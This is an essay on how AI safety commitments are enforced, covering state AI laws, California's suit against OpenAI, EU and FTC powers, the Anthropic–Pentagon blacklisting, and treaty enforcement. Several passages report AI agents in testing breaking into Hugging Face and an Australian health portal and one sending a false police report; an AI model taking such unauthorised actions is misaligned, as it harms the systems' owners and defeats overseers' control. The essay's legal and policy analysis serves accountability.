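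An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be easier for the American public to enforce than for the Chinese public. American voters could punish a president who broke it, while Chinese citizens would risk arrest for trying to punish their leaders, and probably wouldn't hear of the breach. Protest in China can still influence policy. Demonstrations against Covid lockdowns spread through many cities in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the economic damage also pushed it to act. But the lockdowns had confined people to their homes, so everyone knew about them and knew that others were angry too. A secret training run wouldn't make people aware of the breach or of each other's anger.

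## Legal sanctions against AI companies

A court can order a company to hand over records, pay a penalty or change how it works, even if few voters have heard of the case. But someone with the right to sue has to bring the case and show that the company broke a law, not just a promise. Four recent laws give frontier developers specific legal duties.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
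|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due in 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | Civil penalties | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
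| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document each model; for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine in the EU rises with a company's revenue, while California and New York set fixed maximums. New York's maximum triples to $3 million for repeat violations, but that is still a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google.

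California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but New York's law was not. The European Commission gained the power to fine AI companies about three weeks after the break-in. The European duties had applied for almost a year by then, so the Commission could probably punish a failure to meet them that continued into August, but it would struggle to fine a company for the break-in alone.

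### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 lets each large developer decide which safeguards to promise in its framework, but the framework must cover topics that the law lists, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. The company may rewrite the framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

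This gives a written promise a legal force that the 2023 pledges to the White House lacked, but it also exposes companies that make precise promises to more legal risk. One developer might promise to have an outside team attack every model for two weeks before release, while another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both release a model after two days of testing, the first has clearly broken the law, but the second can argue that two days was appropriate. The first company may therefore use vaguer wording in its next framework.

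Lawsuits by victims may discourage companies from writing vague safety frameworks. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published in September 2025, points out that judges and juries could use published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care. If four developers promise two weeks of outside testing, a victim's lawyer can ask why a fifth did so much less. A vague framework would then not protect the fifth company from liability to victims, even though it would protect the company from penalties under SB 53.

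A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has two frameworks, and a watchdog group says the company has neglected the one it wrote for regulators.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune. The group's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards against a model acting on its own. OpenAI said its framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

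The later complaints are about missing ratings. OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it would rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on harmful manipulation, and on loss of control. The ratings determine which safeguards the company must apply. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

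OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit the rules. Capital notes that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework, so a court might treat the omission of the cybersecurity rating as a technicality. The complaint about loss of control is harder to dismiss because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess that risk separately.

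Enforcement depends largely on whether OpenAI promised to publish the ratings or only to make them. If it promised only to make them, outsiders can't tell whether it did. The Midas Project can only complain, so the attorney general would have to demand the records.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in. He had subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. Courts have decades of experience with these two laws, which offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks.

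California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the state, the company deliberately removed protections from experimental models and failed to follow its internal policies. To win on the claim of deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it doesn't have to show that a customer relied on them.

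A public nuisance is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and California can sue over one without identifying an AI rule that OpenAI broke. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that OpenAI's tests put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way.

Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2014, a California court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to deal with lead paint in old homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over its products after selling them. OpenAI can't easily make that argument, because it was running the agents itself. It could argue instead that it has fixed its tests, so there is no longer a nuisance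 to stop.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and the return of money or property OpenAI gained through unfair competition.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

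OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. According to Myrow, California points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have reported intrusions by their own systems, according to NPR. Those reports may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they wouldn't excuse misleading the public.

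Four non-profit groups have brought a wider suit. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It alleges, for example, that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice, so these groups may meet it too.

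A ruling on California's allegations could take years. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, while the company can afford as many as it wants. But the case could have an effect before any judgment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that it might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

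OpenAI can't easily avoid California's enforcement by moving, because it promised to remain in the state when Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to block its corporate restructuring. Other developers have made no such promise, and Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, partly in protest at a Californian law on schools. If a developer moved its tests elsewhere, California could still penalize it for misleading Californian customers but would find it harder to regulate the tests.

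### Federal pre-emption and the FTC

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from Congress or the courts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration has since turned to the courts, where the US Justice Department and Musk's xAI are both challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

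SB 53 is an obvious target for pre-emption because it deals only with AI. California's laws on nuisance and unfair competition apply to every business, so Congress would have to word a ban very broadly to stop the case against OpenAI. States that want to keep the ability to punish developers therefore have good reason to bring some cases under their older laws.

According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its industry-wide inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, though Myrow describes the inquiry as a response to that incident. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically negotiates a 20-year order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

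Facebook settled an FTC privacy case by accepting an order that took effect in 2012. The agency later accused the company of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. An FTC order against a frontier AI developer might likewise do little to punish the company's conduct in 2026 but make later violations much more expensive.

### Does European law cover models in testing?

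The European Commission has sent requests for information, and press reports say it plans to open formal proceedings. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a provider that gives false or incomplete answers. If OpenAI had responded to a formal European request the way California alleges it responded to the state's subpoenas, the Commission could have fined it up to 3% of its turnover for the response alone.

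A fine for the break-in itself would be harder to justify under the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI was not selling. The Act therefore arguably did not cover those agents, however dangerous the tests were.

The opposite reading relies on another part of the same law, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. This duty would achieve little if it began only after development was over. The Commission's guidelines support this reading because they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run.

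The AI Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission might have a better case over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. Engadget notes that the agents used several models, including GPT-5.6. The Commission could argue that OpenAI must manage the risks of a model it sells wherever the model runs, including in OpenAI's own tests. No European court has settled the question. SB 53 is clearer, because it requires large developers to say how they manage risks from models they use only internally. If the narrow reading of European law is right, a developer could avoid its safety duties for months by using its most dangerous model only internally.

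The Commission also has limited staff and faces opposition from the US government. Its AI Office reported having more than 125 employees in 2025, many of whom do other work. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

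These fines show that American pressure hasn't stopped European enforcement. That pressure may still have made the Commission slower or more lenient, and outsiders can't know how large the fines would have been without it. A frontier developer could reasonably expect the US government to object to a heavy fine and the Commission to impose a smaller one as a result.

### What each remedy does to the incentive

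Fines are the simplest remedy, but a company can treat a predictable fine as a cost of doing business. *A Fine is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, gives a small example from day-care centres in Israel. When some centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. A frontier developer facing a modest fine for skipping a test could similarly see the fine as payment for skipping it.

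Making a company surrender what it gained from a breach removes the motive, but the gain is hard to measure. OpenAI earned nothing directly from the tests in July, though it may have saved time by testing carelessly. A judge would have to estimate how much sooner its next model came out and how much that was worth. The FTC has sometimes avoided this calculation. In 2021, it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from customers' photos without proper consent. Losing a frontier model would hurt a developer far more than almost any fine, so courts would probably reserve deletion for the most serious cases.

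A judge can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to change its practices. Narrow orders are the easiest to enforce. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop only the internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. An inspector could check whether those tests had stopped. If an order told a company to monitor agents "adequately", the judge would have to decide what that meant, and the best-informed witnesses would be the company's own engineers.

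Excluding a company from a market works quickly. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access within about a month, after adding an age check and giving users more control over their data. The European Commission can go further under the AI Act and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Exclusion is a stronger threat in a larger market, but more customers there will complain to the regulator.

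People held personally liable can't pass the whole cost on to shareholders. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The state's Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. Florida also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

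An executive who fears prison may take more care, or may try harder to hide what went wrong. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber's security, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned that hackers had stolen data on millions of users and hid the theft from the agency. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors could prove their case because he knew about the theft. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what their agents were doing, so it would be hard to show that any of them broke the law on purpose. A law could address this by requiring a named executive to certify each test's safeguards beforehand, much as US chief executives must certify their companies' accounts.

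### Evidence on corporate deterrence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson et al., 2014), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, found that laws or punishments alone had little consistent effect on corporate crime. Regulatory measures such as inspections worked better for companies, although the results varied. The most consistent deterrent was a combination of measures, such as inspections backed by advice and penalties. Many of the studies had weak designs, so the review is better evidence for combining measures than for the strength of any one of them.

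Research on pollution gives more reason to think fines work. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined, which had seen that the regulator was willing to act. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

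The few frontier developers watch each other closely, so a first penalty against OpenAI could also deter Anthropic or Google, though it would probably have to be substantial. Developers differ from paper mills, which deal with the same regulator for decades and can easily measure what they discharge, whereas a developer may not know whether it is complying.

More inspections don't always help. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged extra inspections for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants in Gujarat (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Pollution hardly fell on average. Inspectors had already been visiting the plants they suspected most, and the extra visits mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish. A small agency regulating AI might do better to investigate the developers it suspects most thoroughly than to visit every developer on a schedule.

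Regulators can also save their heavy penalties for repeat offenders. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses data on American air pollution to estimate that the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if regulators collected the same total in fines but stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. New York does this on a very small scale by setting a higher maximum penalty for later violations.

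### Boeing's broken bargain

Boeing's case shows how a threatened prosecution can lose its force. Two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. US prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator by withholding information about the plane's flight-control software. In January 2021, they agreed to postpone the case for three years. In return, Boeing agreed to strengthen its fraud-prevention programme and pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises.

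On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. That May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing said it had honoured the terms, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor.

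Boeing's guilty plea never took effect because Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly over how the government planned to choose the monitor. The next administration negotiated another agreement, which had no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a consultant. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion, including $455 million to improve its own safety, quality and compliance. O'Connor criticised the agreement and doubted that it served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he concluded that he lacked the authority to stop prosecutors from dropping the case.

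Boeing paid for the alleged breach, but far less than a company might expect after prosecutors accuse it of breaking an agreement with them. A company convicted of a crime can lose its government contracts, and the government buys many of its military aircraft from Boeing, so prosecutors could threaten a conviction more easily than they could accept the consequences of one.

A deferred prosecution agreement with a frontier AI developer would be hard to enforce if the Pentagon depended on the developer's models, as it depends on Boeing's aircraft. Boeing's 2021 agreement had no independent monitor, so prosecutors relied heavily on what the company reported about itself. It also set no penalties for a partial breach, so prosecutors had to either prosecute the company or renegotiate. An agreement with a developer could include an outside monitor from the first day and set payments for specific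 failures, such as $50 million for each month in which the company tested dangerous models without the isolation it had promised.

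## Holding a government to its own rules

A court can send officials to seize money from a company that refuses to pay a fine, but if a government refuses to obey a court, the officials who would have to use force against it work for that government. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A government that passes a law limiting its own use of AI therefore has nobody above it to make it comply.

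Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue in *Law for States* that constitutional law shares this weakness, which lawyers usually associate with international law. International law has no central legislature to clarify its rules, no court that every state must obey and no police. Similarly, the key phrases of a constitution are often vague and hard to amend, a president can dispute a court's reading of them, and no outside power can force him to give way. In their view, whether a law is domestic or international often matters less than whether it binds governments or is ordinary law that governments apply to everyone else. If they are right, a statute limiting the Pentagon's use of AI has more in common with a treaty than with California's SB 53.

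On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a reviewer of the article objects that game theory may explain why states comply but can't explain what makes a rule law. Only the first question matters for deterrence. A bigger difficulty is that governments usually obey their own courts and can't refuse to appear before them, though they can refuse to appear before most international courts. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Goldsmith and Levinson compared the balance of power between states with James Madison's idea of a constitution. Madison wanted each part of a government to have the means and a motive to resist the others. How well a government keeps its own rules depends largely on whether its parts can still resist each other and have reason to.

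### Courts and legislatures

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave the mills back the same day, although he, not the judges, commanded the army. Openly defying the Court would have been an unusually clear breach, the kind that helps citizens coordinate against a ruler.

Courts have little besides shame to make government agencies obey their orders. For *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Nicholas Parrillo reviewed thousands of US federal court opinions and docket sheets to find out what happens when agencies disobey. Judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked the fines and jail terms. Parrillo thinks contempt findings still deter officials by shaming them. Shame probably deters officials less when their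 president and party approve of the defiance.

A determined executive branch seldom needs to defy a court openly. It can appeal, comply slowly or try again on a different legal basis. Courts blocked all or part of the first two versions of President Trump's 2017 ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, but the Supreme Court upheld the third. Secrecy also helps the executive branch defeat legal challenges. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the programme would affect them. People harmed by a secret military AI system would face the same problem.

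Legislatures can stop a government project by cutting off its money. In 1973, Congress set a date after which the government could spend nothing on combat in Indochina, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. This works when a project is expensive, appears in the budget and is opposed by most legislators. Ronald Reagan's officials got around a ban on military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua partly by secretly selling weapons to Iran and sending the rebels some of the proceeds.

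Congress's control of the budget limits military AI less than it limits a war, because private investors pay for most AI development. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. Congress would do better to forbid particular uses than to cut the budget, but it also has to want to confront the president. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American legislators tend to side with a president of their own party, so Congress checks the president mainly when the other party controls it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Trump could veto a ban on some military use of AI, but Congress could refuse to pass a budget that doesn't include the ban.

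### States, inspectors and officials who refuse

American states have their own voters, taxes and courts, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the federal government can't order state officials to run a federal programme. This independence let California sue OpenAI while the White House favoured self-regulation. The federal government can respond by withholding grants or overriding state law. States also generally can't regulate how federal agencies operate, so California can restrain a company that supplies the Pentagon but not the Pentagon itself.

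Inspectors general provide verification inside the government by investigating misconduct in their own departments and reporting to both the department's head and Congress. They can demand records that no journalist could get, but they can't punish anyone. Pete Hegseth kept his job as defence secretary after the Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that he had broken department policy by sending sensitive information about a military operation over the messaging app Signal.

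A president can also fire inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. A defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national-security grounds, although Congress must then receive a report.

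Leaders also need people to carry out their orders. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. But the refusals alerted the public, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor. Refusal works best when an order needs many people's cooperation and they can tell that it is unlawful. Leaders can make refusal less likely by promoting loyal people, keeping the legal reasoning secret or promising pardons.

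AI could further weaken the restraints on a government. A government that wants to monitor its critics needs many analysts, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. If AI agents did most of the work, far fewer people would be in a position to do either. A developer could restore some of this restraint by refusing to supply its models for such work, but the government can pressure the developer too.

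### The two limits that Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

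These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so it relied on the department to follow them.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. The second point is the main reason "all lawful uses" did not reassure the company, since a promise to obey the law would not rule out any surveillance the law fails to prohibit.

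The department also had a serious argument. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how a democracy fights, and a supplier with a veto could endanger an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The department could have avoided that risk by buying from another supplier. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors.

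### From lost customer to blacklist

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

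Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed days later and was based on a four-page memorandum by Michael.

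The agencies showed little sign of resisting. Some cut off Claude within hours. In internal messages, the State Department gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The court later found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had unlawfully ended their use of Claude. Officials may not have seen an order to stop using a software product as something to refuse, especially when they could switch to a competitor.

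The $200 million agreement was worth about $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full blacklist would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first statute. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and Lin later noted that it had complied for more than five months.

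The case also forced the government to narrow its claims. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, Justice Department lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work outside their military contracts, which Hegseth's announcement had ruled out.

On 27 August, Lin decided the case largely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

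The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the statute in that case as rarely used. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

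On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

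Henderson's reading seems more workable. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and could send a harmful update, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any that disagreed with the Pentagon. But judges rarely want to second-guess a defence secretary about military software, so the majority's view may survive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) wrote that the court would probably agree, because in three major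 cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from work contractors do for it, while other agencies can still use Claude. In September, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits described in Lin's judgment.

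### What a customer's power does to safety promises

Lin's orders restrained the government. Without them, military suppliers might have had to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. But the government had used two statutes to try to exclude Anthropic from defence work, and it needed to win only one of the two cases.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Whatever its motive, other developers have seen that keeping a restriction can cost more than dropping it. Anthropic could afford the loss and later listed its shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, but a start-up that sells mostly to the government could not afford a similar loss.

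Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company to help. One developer's restrictions should do little to reassure foreign governments, because the Pentagon can replace that developer in months.

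### Companies, governments and states compared

The rows on punishment and force show Goldsmith and Levinson's distinction most clearly. Domestic and international rules for governments differ more in who judges a breach and how easily the violator can leave than in punishment or force.

| | A company under domestic law | A government under domestic law | A state under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
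| Who detects a breach? | Regulators, auditors, employees and victims | Inspectors general, legislators, journalists and officials who leak | Other states' intelligence services, and inspectors if the treaty allows them |
| Who judges it? | Courts, whether or not the company agrees | The country's own courts, which often defer on national security | Usually each of the other states; an international court only with consent |
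| Who punishes it? | Courts and regulators | Voters and legislators; courts mostly issue orders | Other states, by withholding cooperation or imposing sanctions |
| Is force available? | Yes | Hardly, because the executive commands the police and army | Only by going to war or through the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto |
| Is exit possible? | Only by moving or giving up the market | No, but a government can change the law or claim emergency powers | Often, after giving notice |

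The middle column describes a democracy with independent courts. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts, the legislature and the inspectors, so the Chinese government would be deterred from breaking an AI agreement with the United States mainly by how America would respond if it broke the agreement.

Domestic law can also make a treaty harder to leave. In practice, an American president can withdraw from a treaty without asking Congress. Jimmy Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him in 1979. But a president can't repeal a statute alone. If Congress wrote a treaty's limits on AI into a statute that didn't depend on the treaty, those limits would still apply at home after a president withdrew.

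## Enforcement between states: what past treaties show

When a government breaks a treaty, the other members have to respond themselves. The simplest response is reciprocity, which means denying the violator the same kind of benefit it has denied them. In 1978, France refused to let the American airline Pan Am move passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, so the United States prepared to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted the American measure because it was roughly equivalent to the alleged breach.

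Reciprocity does little to enforce a treaty that protects something everyone shares. No government would answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. If one state secretly trained a dangerous AI model, a second state that did the same would add to the danger it wanted to prevent. The other members can instead retaliate in a different field, for example by imposing a tariff, or withdraw the violator's membership benefits.

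In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use "outcasting" for all nonviolent enforcement that denies a violator the benefits of cooperation. They point out that negotiators can create benefits so that they can be withheld from violators. A country that accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can get technical help with civilian nuclear power, and the agency can withdraw that help if the country blocks its inspectors. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, can expel a member that defies the convention's court.

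Members of an organization can't easily use expulsion against the same state twice. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, and Russia then passed a law against carrying out later judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The other members had already used their strongest sanction and, by expelling Russia, had lost a channel of influence over it.

Outcasting also works poorly against a state that the others depend on. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Antigua hadn't done so. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States and relied on it for security, so a trade dispute would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States.

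### Who bears the cost of punishing

Even states strong enough to punish a violator would each prefer to leave the job to others. Suppose ten governments are considering a trade ban. Each government that joins loses $1 billion in exports, but the pressure it adds on the violator is worth $300 million to each of the ten. If all ten join, each gains $3 billion and loses $1 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. But a government that stays out while the other nine join gains $2.7 billion and loses nothing. Each government does better by staying out whatever the others do, so there may be no ban.

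Hathaway and Shapiro suggest requiring states to take part in sanctions, because they conclude that compulsory sanctions generally work better than voluntary ones. In 1963, the UN Security Council asked members to stop selling arms to South Africa, but it did not make the embargo binding until 1977. In 1992, the Council ordered all states to impose sanctions on Libya, which was suspected of involvement in the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually handed over two suspects for trial.

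That comparison probably makes compulsory sanctions look more effective than they are. The Council can impose them only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them, so they tend to fall on states without a powerful protector, which are easier to pressure anyway. States also have to enforce the duty to punish. If a government quietly keeps trading with the violator, the others must decide whether to punish that government too, despite the harm to themselves.

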